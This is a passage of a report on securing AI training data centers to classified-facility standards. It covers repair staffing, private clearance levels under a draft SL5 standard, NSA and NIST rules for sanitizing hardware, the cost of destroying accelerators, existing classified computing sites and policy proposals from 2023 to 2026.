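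Crews could save time by combining repairs. Suppose 20 minutes of each hour goes to entry, paperwork and tool checks, and 40 to the replacement. If crews made daily rounds of each building instead of a separate visit for each failure, they would need two entries per building per day, and the total would fall from 218 person-hours to 156.

Weekly rounds of each hall would take about 155 person-hours a day, almost as many as daily rounds, but would leave an average of 380 failed accelerators idle, at a cost of about $18,000 a day. Daily rounds would leave about 55 idle, at a cost of $2,600 a day. Daily rounds are better for routine work, although it still makes sense to save up the faults that need an outside specialist.

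Postponing repairs for longer would be very expensive. If the campus replaced nothing for a year, an average of about 20,000 accelerators would be idle, and the lost computing would be worth about $350 million. The two-person crews cost only $8 million a year at $100 per person-hour. The main reason to defer repairs would therefore be a shortage of cleared staff, not their pay.

Robots could help, but bench repairs could cancel nearly all of the labor they save. If robots swapped 80 percent of the failed servers for spares without human help, crews would spend 44 person-hours replacing the other 22 or so, and two employees looking after the robots around the clock would add 48. This would reduce the total from 218 person-hours to 92. But people would still have to repair the 87 servers that the robots removed. If two people spent 40 minutes on each, the repairs would add 116 person-hours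 and bring the total to 208.

Robots would save more labor if one person could do the bench work alone, which may be acceptable because the server would already be off the network and the company could have cleared its memory. Robots would also keep people away from running racks, which may matter more than the labor saved. But the operator would have to secure robots that can reach every rack and probably have their own maintenance contractor.

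### The SL5 Standard's private clearances

A company with no classified contract can't sponsor its employees for government clearances. The SL5 Standard therefore creates a private system with five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. The Office of Personnel Management's *Position Designation System with Glossary* (2017) sorts national security jobs into three levels. The private scale starts lower, with ordinary corporate access, and ends with the custodians of model weights.

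| Level | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard nondisclosure agreement and notice of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also gives notice of travel and accepts that some actions need two people's approval |
| SenL-5 | Also follows special rules for custodians and accepts restrictions after leaving |

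Everyone fills out a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modeled on the government's. The company checks the answers against sources that private employers may lawfully use. For the top two levels, it also interviews the applicant and the applicant's references. It rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and monitors them between screenings, more intensively at higher levels.

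Only SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A SenL-5 holder must continuously escort anyone else, including a SenL-4 employee or a vendor's technician, and the company must log everything the visitor does. If the visitor doesn't count as one of the two authorized people, each vendor repair takes three people, the technician and two authorized people, as in the right-hand column of the staffing table.

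Under this arrangement, the 45 or so employees who replace accelerators would need the same level as the custodians of the weights, although their jobs give them no reason to read or copy a model. The standard also requires at least one SenL-5 custodian to take part in approving operations on the weights. A company should keep a separate list of people who may give that approval, so that permission to enter the hall doesn't also give someone authority over the model.

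Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is inherently limited. An employer can call references and search court records but has no access to intelligence files that might show an applicant's contacts with a foreign service. That is a serious gap in a system meant to stop the most capable states. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or a new law to close it. The draft also has no settled method for screening non-US citizens or staff at foreign offices to an equivalent standard. This matters more here than in a SCIF because the private system doesn't exclude them.

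State privacy law may also restrict the monitoring. The draft lists two California laws and one Illinois law as open problems. The California laws regulate background reports and give employees rights over the personal data their employer holds. The Illinois law requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans. Moving the data center to another state would solve only part of the problem, because the protected network can extend to offices in San Francisco, where researchers at the higher levels would still work under California law.

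## Replacing, sanitizing and destroying hardware

Whenever technicians replace a part in a data hall, the new part may contain an implant and the old one may contain secrets. The example campus would remove about 40,000 failed accelerators a year and replace its whole fleet every four or five years as better chips became available. An office SCIF might dispose of a few dozen old drives in the same time.

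### Checking parts before they go in

The purchase contract is the company's first chance to control what hardware comes in. The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for contracts that specify an accelerator's security features, and for tests on a sample before the buyer accepts delivery. The tests check that the server can't read the accelerator's protected memory, that the accelerator can prove its identity cryptographically, and that it rejects unsigned firmware. Critical hardware also needs physical inspection, such as X-rays and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterward.

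Sampling works well against widespread problems. If 1 percent of the campus's accelerators were counterfeit, testing 300 at random would give a 95 percent chance of picking at least one. But if an attacker had altered only 10 of the 443,000, the company would have to test about 115,000 for the same chance, and the test would still have to detect the alteration.

A company can reduce this risk by drawing its spares at random from a large sealed stock, as with building materials. It could also X-ray every replacement accelerator. At 10 minutes each, 109 a day would take 18 hours of machine time. An X-ray might reveal an extra chip on the board, but probably not a change to the circuits inside a processor, because they are far too small.

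IAPS considers hardware made in China especially risky but warns that products made elsewhere may be vulnerable too. A company can therefore use the country of origin to decide what to inspect first, but it should inspect hardware from other countries too. Vendors may also send refurbished parts as warranty replacements. These parts have already passed through another customer's building and a repair shop, so the company should either require new parts in the contract or inspect refurbished ones just as closely as other hardware.

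### What remains in each component

Volatile memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and non-volatile memory keeps them. An accelerator server contains both kinds, often on the same circuit board.

| Component | Keeps data without power? | What could remain | Treatment under the rules for classified storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | No, apart from a brief remnant | Weights | One hour without power |
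| Main memory | Usually no | Weights, keys, code | One hour without power; destruction for non-volatile types |
| Solid-state drives | Yes | Saved weights, logs, keys | Disintegration or incineration |
| Firmware chips | Yes | Implants, settings, perhaps keys | Disintegration or incineration |
| Network cards | Firmware yes, working memory no | Fragments of traffic, credentials, implants | One hour without power, and destruction of the firmware chips |
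| Management controllers | Settings yes, working memory no | Passwords, logs, implants | Same as network cards |
| Key storage inside the accelerator | Often yes | Identity keys, perhaps others | Destruction, unless an official accepts another method |

High-bandwidth memory is stacked DRAM, the same basic type of memory as a server's main memory. It sits in the same package as the accelerator's processor, so technicians can't remove it. An accelerator with 192 gigabytes of it could hold nearly a tenth of a two-terabyte model unencrypted.

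DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away within seconds or minutes at room temperature but much more slowly in the cold. In a cold boot attack, a thief chills the memory, moves it quickly to another computer and reads what is left. High-bandwidth memory is harder to attack this way because it can't be moved without its processor. A thief might still read it by restarting the whole accelerator in a portable server, if the accelerator's firmware didn't clear the memory first.

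Firmware chips are too small to hold a model, but they can hold many keys. A 32-megabyte chip could store a million 32-byte keys, but less than one fifty-thousandth of a two-terabyte model. The chip normally contains only the manufacturer's code. Malicious software with control of the server could hide a key there, and the key would leave the building when the board did.

A buyer can't always tell what memory a board contains. NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) advises owners to ask the manufacturer for a statement of volatility, which lists the memory in a product. The best time to ask is before purchase, while the buyer can still choose another product.

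### The rules for classified storage

Sanitization, in NSA's definition, removes information so that nobody can recover it with any known technique or analysis. The methods depend on the medium:

| Medium | Approved methods |
|---|---|
| Magnetic hard disk | Degauss and then bend the platters; disintegrate; or incinerate above 670°C |
| Heat-assisted magnetic disk | Incinerate above 670°C |
| Hybrid disk (magnetic with flash memory) | Disintegrate; incinerate above 670°C; or separate the circuit board and treat each part by its own rule |
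| Solid-state drive, flash chip, or circuit board that carries one | Disintegrate, or incinerate above 500°C |
| DRAM, SRAM and volatile programmable chips | Same as solid-state drives, or remove all power for an hour |

Degaussing means erasing a disk with a strong magnetic field. It has no effect on flash memory, which stores data as electric charge. Disintegration means cutting the device into small particles.

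The manual gives a 2-millimeter particle size for magnetic tape but none for disks, solid-state drives or circuit boards. For those, NSA requires a machine from its evaluated products lists, which it updates every quarter. A Defense Department checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Traditional Security Checklist* (2026), has allowed only listed equipment for destroying classified information since 2011. NSA's October 2025 list of hard-disk destruction devices (NSA, 2025) includes the GigaBiter GB21, a disintegrator that also accepts circuit boards and enterprise solid-state drives. Approvals can change, so an operator should check the current list before buying a machine.

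Sorting the drives correctly is hard. NSA warns that some hard disks and solid-state drives look identical from outside, and that data center disks made after 2012 may be hybrids of the two. Disks made after 2020 may use heat-assisted recording, in which a laser warms the disk as it writes. Technicians can recognize these by the laser notice on the label. A furnace on the campus to destroy them would probably need an environmental permit, so the easiest solution is not to buy heat-assisted drives for protected halls.

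The power-removal rule is far more convenient. At 109 replacements a day, only four or five accelerators would be sitting unpowered for the required hour at any time. Technicians have to disconnect backup batteries as well as the main supply, and NSA tells them to hold down the power button after unplugging the equipment to discharge its capacitors. The rule doesn't cover newer kinds of memory, such as magnetic RAM, that keep their contents without power.

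Once a device has been sanitized, its owner reviews the risk and formally treats the remains as unclassified. This step, called administrative declassification, must happen before the remains can go to a recycler. NSA also wants operators to destroy devices in bulk where feasible and mix the debris.

NSA and its contractors must follow this manual. Other contractors follow instructions from the government body that oversees their security, so a company with a sponsored hall should ask which version of the rules applies to it.

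### When encryption counts

NIST's SP 800-88 is the main civilian guidance on media sanitization. Its second revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), replaced the 2014 edition in September. The goal is to make data recovery infeasible "for a given level of effort", so an organization can choose a method according to the sensitivity of its data. According to NIST's announcement, the final text replaces most instructions for particular techniques with references to IEEE 2883, NSA's specifications or a standard the organization has approved.

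The July 2025 draft, NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), describes three levels:

- **Clear** protects against someone who uses the device's normal interface, for example by overwriting everything a user can reach.
- **Purge** defeats laboratory techniques but leaves the device potentially reusable.
- **Destroy** also defeats laboratory techniques and leaves the device unable to store data.

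Overwriting is a poor way to sanitize solid-state drives because they contain spare memory that ordinary commands can't reach. In NIST's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of memory, but the user can access only 900. The other 124 gigabytes could hold 6 percent of a two-terabyte model.

Cryptographic erase solves this problem. The drive encrypts everything it stores, and the owner sanitizes it by erasing the key, which typically takes a fraction of a second. This is the main exception to the final edition's removal of technical detail. The draft sets several conditions for relying on it:

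- The drive must have encrypted all the sensitive data before storing it. Turning on encryption later isn't enough, because unencrypted remnants may survive.
- The owner must know where the keys are and erase every copy, including backups.
- The encryption must be strong, and federal agencies must use modules validated under FIPS 140.

A failed drive may not respond to an erase command. If the encryption key is stored only on the company's key servers and never on the drive, staff can make the data unreadable by deleting the key there, even if the drive doesn't respond. NIST's draft is cautious about keys stored outside the drive because a forgotten backup of the key would make the data readable again. The final version clarifies when such keys are potentially acceptable, according to NIST's announcement.

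Encryption doesn't change the disposal method for classified storage. The NSA's manual doesn't list key deletion among its procedures, so an encrypted solid-state drive goes to the same disintegrator or furnace as an unencrypted one. Encryption still protects the data if someone steals the drive on the way to destruction.

A private company protecting commercial weights can choose either approach but has good reason to combine them. The NIST draft advises against shredding and pulverizing for all but the least sensitive data because modern media store data so densely. At 10 gigabits per square millimeter, which flash manufacturers have already exceeded, a fragment 2 millimeters on each side holds 5 gigabytes. Reading that fragment would be extremely difficult, and if the company had encrypted the drive from the start and deleted the key, anyone who managed it would recover only data they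 couldn't decrypt.

Existing guidance for large computers adds little to these rules. The draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) adapts 60 security controls to supercomputers but leaves the ordinary media sanitization control unchanged. The SL5 draft has no section on sanitizing media or disposing of components. However, this first version mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, and Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to also adopt most controls from existing high-security standards.

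### Taking a failed part out

A broken accelerator may not respond when software tries to clear its memory. Technicians therefore treat the memory as still holding data until the part has been without power for an hour.

Staff scan the board's serial number, remove the board and lock it in a cabinet inside the boundary. After an hour, someone else checks the serial number against the work order and sends the board for release, repair or destruction. Drives go straight to destruction. The encrypted drives that carry weights between enclaves need the same tracking when they wear out.

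NIST's draft includes a sample certificate for recording how an organization sanitized each device. More than 100 boards leave every day, so the operator should generate these records automatically and compare them with the inventory daily. One missing accelerator would be easy to overlook among 443,000, and a careful thief might label it as destroyed. Two people should therefore witness the destruction of any part that held weights or keys in non-volatile memory.

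### What destroying everything would cost

A company can normally return a failed accelerator under warranty for a replacement, and it can sell old accelerators when it upgrades. The 128-accelerator second-hand cluster described earlier shows that some buyers will use them. If all hardware had to stay inside the facility and be destroyed there, the company would lose both the warranty replacements and the resale income.

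Large buyers negotiate prices privately, so the following estimate assumes $30,000 per accelerator. It also assumes a three-year warranty, failures spread evenly over the fleet's life, and a resale value of 20 percent of the purchase price after four years or 10 percent after five.

| Each year | Fleet replaced every 4 years | Fleet replaced every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators retired | 111,000 | 89,000 |
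| Accelerators that fail | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Total leaving service | 151,000 | 129,000 |
| Failures under warranty | 30,000 | 24,000 |
| Warranty replacements lost | $900 million | $720 million |
| Resale value lost | $670 million | $270 million |
| Total loss | $1.57 billion | $990 million |

Even the lower total, which the company would lose every year, exceeds the $770 million estimated earlier for building all eight SCIFs. It would also be more than a third of the fleet's annual cost, which is $2.7 billion if $13.3 billion of accelerators last five years.

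At a failure rate of 3 percent a year instead of 9, the five-year case would have 8,000 warranty failures a year, and the total loss would fall to about $510 million. Losses are also proportional to the price of the accelerators, so they would be a third lower at $20,000 per accelerator.

Drives are a much smaller problem. If the campus had four solid-state drives for every eight accelerators, it would own about 220,000. If each could be resold for $200, destroying them all every five years would cost about $9 million a year in lost resale value, plus the cost of the work. That saving is little reason to take risks with used drives.

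### Whole boards or only the chips that keep data

Most of an accelerator's value is in its processor and high-bandwidth memory, and the non-volatile chips that need destroying are cheap. A workshop inside the boundary could remove those chips, install new ones loaded with clean firmware and test the board.

If this cost $500 per accelerator, treating the 113,000 worth returning or reselling each year in the five-year case would cost about $57 million, and treating the 141,000 in the four-year case would cost about $71 million. Either figure is a small fraction of the loss from destroying whole boards. But the savings depend on vendors accepting modified boards for warranty claims and on second-hand buyers trusting them.

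NSA already allows similar treatment for some equipment. Technicians may separate a hybrid drive's circuit board from its magnetic disk and sanitize each differently, or remove the memory chips from a printer before cleaning the rest. The manual doesn't discuss accelerators, though, and its glossary defines sanitization as a process that leaves a storage device inoperable, which is confusing because DRAM still works after an hour without power. A company with a sponsored hall would need a written decision before it sold any accelerator that had processed SCI.

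Security features inside the processor may also prevent this approach. The SL5 draft requires a key store in each accelerator and suggests storing the accelerator's identity in factory-set fuses. Technicians can't remove either without destroying the processor. A factory identity key contains no information about the weights, but an official might not accept the vendor's word that the same storage holds no other secrets. Vendors could help by providing a command that permanently erases every customer key and letting an independent laboratory check that it works.

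Destroying whole boards also protects against hidden chips. An attacker could hide a flash chip on an accelerator before delivery, have it copy weights as they passed through, and then make the accelerator appear to fail. The company would then send out the stolen weights when it returned the accelerator under warranty. The statement of volatility would not list the hidden chip, and a workshop that removed only the known chips would leave it in place.

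X-rays reduce this risk if the company keeps an image of every board taken on arrival and a reference image of a known good board. Comparing a board's arrival image with a later one can reveal changes made inside the building. The company needs the reference image to detect a chip that was there from the start, and could make it by taking apart a few boards from different shipments.

### Ways to keep more of the value

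Negotiating warranty terms with vendors could save the most money. Some server manufacturers sell plans that let customers keep failed drives and still receive replacements, and a campus this large could ask for the same terms for accelerators. At a 9 percent annual failure rate, replacing the accelerators that fail over three years under warranty would cost 27 percent of the fleet's purchase price, so a clause that cost less than that would be worth buying. The vendor should be willing to sell it for less, because it loses only what it could have recovered by repairing the returned parts.

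On-site repair keeps the parts inside the boundary. If a workshop could fix half of the 40,000 accelerators that fail each year, the company would avoid shipping or replacing 20,000 of them. The workshop would need the vendor's test equipment and software, and probably some of its specialists. It could reasonably replace a faulty connector, but repairing high-bandwidth memory may require a chip factory.

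Many server processors can encrypt main memory with a key that disappears at shutdown, which makes any remaining data unreadable. This adds little to disposal because, under NSA's rules, an hour without power is already enough to sanitize DRAM. The main benefit of encryption is protection against someone who removes a part soon after shutdown or attaches a probe to a running machine. Because accelerators have to decrypt data to use it, the SL5 draft also requires protection against physical tampering, which may include automatically erasing secrets when the accelerator detects an attack.

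Removable storage is probably the easiest change for a company still choosing its servers. Accelerator servers can boot over the network and save their work to separate storage racks, so they don't need their own drives. Firmware chips in sockets would take a minute to replace, while replacing soldered ones requires a skilled technician and risks damaging the board. Sockets also make it easier for an intruder to swap a chip, so they make sense only if the hardware verifies its firmware every time it boots.

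Operators could also move older accelerators to less demanding work inside the same boundary, such as running trained models. This postpones disposal, but the campus has a fixed power supply, so each old accelerator uses electricity that a newer one could use more productively.

For commercial weights on the example campus, the best compromise is to encrypt every drive from its first use, destroy drives and firmware chips on site, and leave accelerators without power for an hour and X-ray them before returning or selling them. The few machines in the key-server room should never leave intact. If one hall held SCI, the company should budget for destroying that hall's accelerators whole until an official approved an alternative. In the five-year case, that would cost about $31 million a year, which the company could include in the price of the government contract.

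## Classified clouds and intelligence data centers already built

Government agencies already use large computers to process classified information, and their sites show the scale at which SCIF rules have been applied. The largest SCIF with a published power figure is the National Security Agency's data center in Utah, which needs 65 megawatts, about one-fifteenth of what the example campus needs. Amazon plans far more capacity for government work, some of it classified, but most of that expansion has not been built.

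### The Utah Data Center

Construction of the Utah Data Center began on January 6, 2011, at Camp Williams, a National Guard post south of Salt Lake City. NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011) names NSA as the lead agency for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Data Center Knowledge, an industry news site, cited the Army's information for contractors in reporting that the building would be a SCIF. The first phase needed 30 megawatts, and another 35 might be needed later. By June 2013, NSA was giving the full figure of 65 megawatts, according to WYSU's public radio report *Amid Data Controversy, NSA Builds Its Biggest Data Farm* (2013).

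Published floor areas range from 1 million to 1.5 million square feet, but all include the same 100,000 square feet of computing space. Jacobs' *Delivering resilient data center infrastructure to support Utah’s growing digital economy*, a contractor's account, lists another 1.35 million square feet for support and administration. The site also has a chiller plant, fuel and water storage, and a vehicle inspection building. WYSU describes the whole area as top secret space, but NSA would have had little reason to put water tanks inside a SCIF, and the SCIF's exact boundary isn't public.

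The accredited data center in Utah already has a power density close to that of an AI data center. Its 65 megawatts come to 650 watts per square foot of computing space, compared with about 580 watts per square foot of building at the example campus. Both figures include power for cooling.

The Utah data center cost about $18 million per megawatt, roughly the same as the Vantage campuses described earlier. Consumer prices have risen by more than 40 percent since 2011, however, so in today's money Utah cost about 50 percent more per megawatt. That premium is much larger than the 5 to 10 percent estimated for SCIF construction on the example campus. The SCIF rules may account for little of it, because Utah has generators for its entire load and 13 times as much support space as computing space.

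NSA expected to open the center in the fall of 2013, less than three years after breaking ground, with about 100 technicians and no analysts. Harvey Davis, who ran NSA's installations, told WYSU that analysts could work anywhere as long as the data reached their network. With the same number of technicians per megawatt, a gigawatt campus would need about 1,500, although a site that large could probably manage with fewer.

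The Utah center's storage capacity is classified, and outside estimates are unreliable. William Binney, a former NSA technical director, estimated it at five zettabytes, or five billion terabytes. Storing that much on the four-terabyte hard drives common in 2013 would take 1.25 billion drives. A spinning drive needs several watts, but the site's entire power supply would provide only about a twentieth of a watt per drive. In May 2013, NSA started work on another data center, two-thirds the size of the Utah facility, at its Maryland headquarters.

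### Supercomputers at the nuclear weapons laboratories

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear weapons, runs classified simulations on some of the world's fastest computers. Much of this work involves Restricted Data, a legal category that covers nuclear weapons design. The Department of Energy has its own rules for protecting Restricted Data, so a building that holds it isn't necessarily a SCIF.

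The computing center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California opened in 2004 and has housed some of the largest classified systems, according to AFCEA, a defense technology association. The building started with a 12-megawatt power supply. By the time Data Center Dynamics interviewed its managers, they had raised that to 45 megawatts without expanding the 48,000-square-foot floor. A project finished in 2022 raised the supply to 85 megawatts and nearly tripled the cooling capacity.

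This history supports putting the power and cooling plant outside the protected boundary. LLNL reports that crews built the new transformers, switchgear and cooling towers beside the computing building, next to a new high-voltage line. The laboratory increased the building's power sevenfold without adding computing floor space. But the last upgrade took more than 15 years to plan and develop, which is too slow for AI companies.

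El Capitan, which Livermore installed after the upgrade, was the world's fastest computer as of November 2025. It can draw about 35 megawatts. SlashGear's *The Top Supercomputer In The World Is Also The Largest* reports that it occupies only 5,900 square feet. Its power density is more than ten times that of the example campus's halls.

Its predecessor, Sierra, had 240 racks and drew 11 megawatts. SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating* reports that the laboratory shut it down in October 2025, after about seven years of classified work. It still worked, but IBM and Nvidia no longer made its chips, and IBM had stopped supporting its operating system. Staff removed the batteries by hand, had the circuit boards and processors shredded, and reduced the flash memory to powder. This is the expensive disposal method considered earlier, although seven-year-old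 processors have little resale value.

The laboratories now buy the same kinds of chips as AI companies. In July, NNSA (2026) announced plans for two Los Alamos computers, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. Mission is expected to be fully deployed in 2027 and Vision in 2028, according to ExecutiveGov's *LANL Transitions Most Production Computing to OpenCHAMI*.

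### The CIA's cloud contracts

Cloud providers rent out computing on machines that many customers share. On February 14, 2013, the CIA awarded Amazon Web Services a contract to build such a service for the intelligence agencies. According to GAO's *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), Amazon would install a copy of its public cloud on government premises and operate it there. It had 270 days to get the first services running, and the contract was worth up to $600 million over its first four years.

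The CIA chose Amazon over IBM because it judged Amazon's technology to be better, even though Amazon's evaluated price was $148 million and IBM's was $94 million. IBM protested, and GAO partly agreed. *Amazon Notches Win In $600M CIA Contract Dispute* (Atkin, 2013) reported that a federal court sided with Amazon in October 2013. Amazon opened its first Top Secret region, a group of data centers run as a unit, in 2014. If the 270 days had started with the court's ruling, they would have ended in early July 2014.

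Amazon lists a Secret region in 2017 and second regions for both Secret and Top Secret data between 2018 and 2025. It doesn't give their power or floor area. One of them could be larger than the Utah Data Center, but there is no public evidence either way.

In November 2020 the CIA replaced the single-supplier contract with one that lets Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM compete for each order. Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020) reports that the new contract runs for 15 years and is worth "tens of billions" of dollars. At the time, only Amazon could host Top Secret data, and Microsoft was the closest to being able to, according to Nextgov's *CIA Awards Secret Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Contract* (2020). Microsoft announced its own Top Secret cloud in December 2020 and made it generally available in August 2021.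 Oracle received authorization for Top Secret work in 2023 and Google in 2024. As with Amazon, little is publicly known about the size of their classified systems.

These clouds have not replaced the agencies' own data centers. In June 2026, 12 years after the first Top Secret region opened, Amazon acknowledged that many systems had yet to migrate. It offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits to move more of their work to the cloud.

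### Copying a public cloud into a disconnected region

A Top Secret region is air-gapped, with no connection to the internet. Building one requires changes to software as well as physical security, because public cloud services constantly rely on shared systems elsewhere. For example, a program may contact separate systems to check a password, verify a security certificate and download software. The region needs its own copy of each system, and engineers have to rewrite any service that depends on an outside connection.

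Most of the provider's engineers also lack the clearances to log in. They write the software on an unclassified network, and cleared operators run it on the classified one. Providers publish little about how they carry updates across, but a safe procedure would have roughly these steps:

1. Engineers build and test the update outside, then sign it cryptographically so that any later change is detectable.
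2. Security staff scan it for malicious code and approve the import.
3. The update enters over a one-way link or on a storage drive that stays inside afterward.
4. Cleared operators check the signature, try the update on a few machines and then install it more widely.
5. If it fails, the operators either reproduce the fault outside or have someone review the error logs before sending them out.

A two-terabyte model would cross a one-way link of 10 gigabits per second in about 27 minutes. Approval and testing can take far longer, and a fault that appears only in the classified region may take several rounds to fix.

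Responsibility for incoming software is also hard to assign. The CIA originally asked its cloud supplier, Amazon, to certify that all the software it provided would be free of viruses. During final negotiations, the CIA agreed to limit this to software Amazon had developed and provided itself. GAO objected because the other bidders had not received the same concession. An AI company would face a similar problem, because training software normally depends on many packages written by outsiders.

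Amazon gives no average delay between the public and classified versions of its services. GPT-4 is one of the few examples with public dates. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and about 14 months later, in May 2024, Microsoft disclosed that the model was running on an isolated cloud for Top Secret work. That was an early attempt, so later models may have taken less time. Security fixes presumably reach classified clouds faster than new products do.

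A similar delay would be much more damaging to a company that trains models. Cloud customers can usually work with last year's version of a database, but researchers change their training code every day. A researcher who normally tries three changes a day, each based on the result of the last, would need three days to do the same work if every import took a day to approve. Researchers would therefore need to write and test their code inside the protected network, which is one reason that network might have to extend to their offices.

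### AI systems in operation and AI systems on paper

Some advanced AI models already run on classified networks. Besides Microsoft's GPT-4 service, Anthropic announced in June 2025 that national security agencies were using versions of its Claude models built for classified work. Amazon reported in June 2026 that CIA analysts were using language models to translate material and find information they might otherwise miss. None of this reveals how many accelerators the agencies have. A few racks can run a finished model for many analysts, so these services don't show that a classified site could train such a model.

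Amazon's expansion is the largest announced project. In the fall of 2025 the company said it would invest up to $50 billion and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the government, starting construction in 2026. The total covers Top Secret and Secret regions as well as GovCloud, which handles unclassified data. Amazon hasn't said how it will divide the capacity among the three. On June 30, 2026, an Amazon vice president still described the 1.3 gigawatts as a goal, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data*.

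In August, Amazon and Nvidia added a plan for 100,000 accelerators for work at Impact Level 6 and above. Impact Level 6 is the Defense Department's category for Secret data in a cloud. The accelerators would need about 225 megawatts at the example campus's power per accelerator. That power may be part of the 1.3 gigawatts or in addition to it. Secret data outside any compartment doesn't require a SCIF, so only some of these accelerators might need one.

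NNSA launched its newest system, a cloud for Secret/Restricted Data, with Amazon on June 30. According to NNSA (2026), it is the first cloud authorized to process such data across the whole agency. It connects laboratories and weapons plants, gives them shared design and simulation tools, and will host NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to apply AI to science. NNSA hasn't given the cloud's location or size.

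The CoreWeave and Leidos plan comes closest to an AI data center inside a SCIF. CoreWeave rents accelerators to AI companies, and Leidos is a large defense contractor. On July 30, 2026, CoreWeave (2026) announced that it planned to offer its cloud within SCIF-accredited data centers, for training and running models. Leidos would support accreditation and handle security operations. The companies named no site, capacity or opening date, and said deployment would depend on government needs and funding.

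The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) cites a CoreWeave filing showing that the companies had not yet signed definitive agreements. CoreWeave has more than a gigawatt of capacity in operation for commercial customers, but the article argues that a shortage of accredited space will limit the project more than a shortage of electricity. That seems right, at least at the start of the project, because the companies would have to find room in an existing SCIF or wait for a new one.

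| Project | Information | Status | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA Utah Data Center | SCI | Built | 65 MW |
| Livermore computing center | Restricted Data | Running | 85 MW supply |
| Amazon's Top Secret regions | Up to Top Secret | Running | None |
| NNSA cloud with Amazon | Secret/Restricted Data | Launched June 2026 | None |
| Amazon's government expansion | Unclassified to Top Secret | Planned | Nearly 1,300 MW |
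| Amazon and Nvidia accelerators | Secret and above | Planned | 100,000 accelerators, perhaps 225 MW |
| CoreWeave and Leidos | Intelligence and defense work | Proposed | None |

### How the example campus compares

Utah's 65 megawatts would supply about two of the campus's 32 data halls. Livermore's 85 megawatts would supply slightly less than three, and El Capitan uses less than half of that power. If Amazon put 5 percent of its planned expansion into one Top Secret site, that site would match Utah's power supply.

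The gap looks smaller if each building is accredited separately, as proposed earlier. A 125-megawatt building would need about twice as much power as the Utah facility and have twice the computing space, but far less total floor area. An accrediting official wouldn't face a radically larger building, but would have eight to approve and inspect, and the company would want to open them in quick succession.

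The links between the buildings have no public precedent at this scale. El Capitan fits in one room, and a cloud region can spread across several sites because most customers' programs use only a small part of it. A training run that used the whole example campus would either send data unencrypted among all eight buildings or pass it through hundreds of encryptors. The Utah data center's size doesn't show whether an official would accept either arrangement.

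### Hardware turnover, users and the kind of work

The example campus would replace hardware much faster than the weapons laboratories do. Livermore kept Sierra's 240 racks for seven years. If the campus replaced its 6,150 racks every four or five years, it would dispose of the equivalent of five or six Sierras each year. That volume would require a permanent disposal operation rather than an occasional project to shred one old supercomputer.

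Users are a greater risk in a classified cloud than on an AI training campus. The CIA's cloud serves many agencies, which run their own programs on shared machines, so the provider has to keep each agency from reading another's data. A training campus might run only a few large programs, all written by one company. Its operator could therefore give far fewer people access to the computers and forbid any software that isn't needed for training.

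An agency can put a model on a classified network because its analysts are on that network too. However, a company that sells access to a model over the internet has customers outside the boundary, so it can't serve them from a fully disconnected data hall. It would need a separate site for customers or a tightly controlled connection, and either would put a copy of the weights closer to the public network.

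Training is easier to isolate. The company could bring in training data over a one-way link, keep the researchers' workstations inside the protected network and remove only the finished weights. A supercomputer laboratory is a better model for this arrangement than a cloud region, because its largest machines also run a single calculation across thousands of processors. But the laboratories' scientists hold clearances, whereas an AI company would have to decide which of its researchers to admit.

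A company needs government work to rent space in a classified cloud, just as it does to lease a SCIF. Amazon's Secret Cloud for Industry, announced in June 2026, gives defense contractors an isolated environment for their own classified programs. Northrop Grumman is the first to use it. Contractors connect from their existing secure facilities.

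## Proposals for government-grade AI data centers, 2023 to 2026

Proposals for high-security AI data centers fall into two groups. Some would protect the AI that government agencies use, and an agency can already sponsor a building for that purpose. Others would protect the commercial sites where companies train their most advanced models, but those sites have no sponsor. The US government has acted mainly on the first group, although the people who started the discussion were mostly worried about the commercial sites.

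### Calls for military-grade security in 2023

In April 2023, Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. One idea was to require especially strict cyber, physical and personnel security for the most capable models, including during training. A month later, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, by Schuett and colleagues, reported a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. On average, the experts agreed with all 50 of the survey's statements, including one that AI companies' security should eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies.

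In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would invest in protecting unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders. They would pay for this themselves, and nobody would inspect the result. President Biden's executive order on AI that October required developers of the largest models to report how they protected their weights, but it set no minimum standard. Neither the companies' commitments nor the order described a building, a budget or an approving official. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

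### Aschenbrenner's isolated clusters

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the first widely read case for SCIFs in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that AI could decide the military balance within a few years and that AI companies' security was too weak to stop Chinese intelligence. Because large training clusters take years to plan and build, he wanted companies to start working on security well before the models became dangerous.

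He proposed that training clusters have no connection to outside networks and be guarded like the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in SCIFs, hold security clearances and accept constant monitoring. The SCIFs were mainly meant to protect research ideas. He considered these as valuable as the model weights, and a fence around a data center can't keep them secret.

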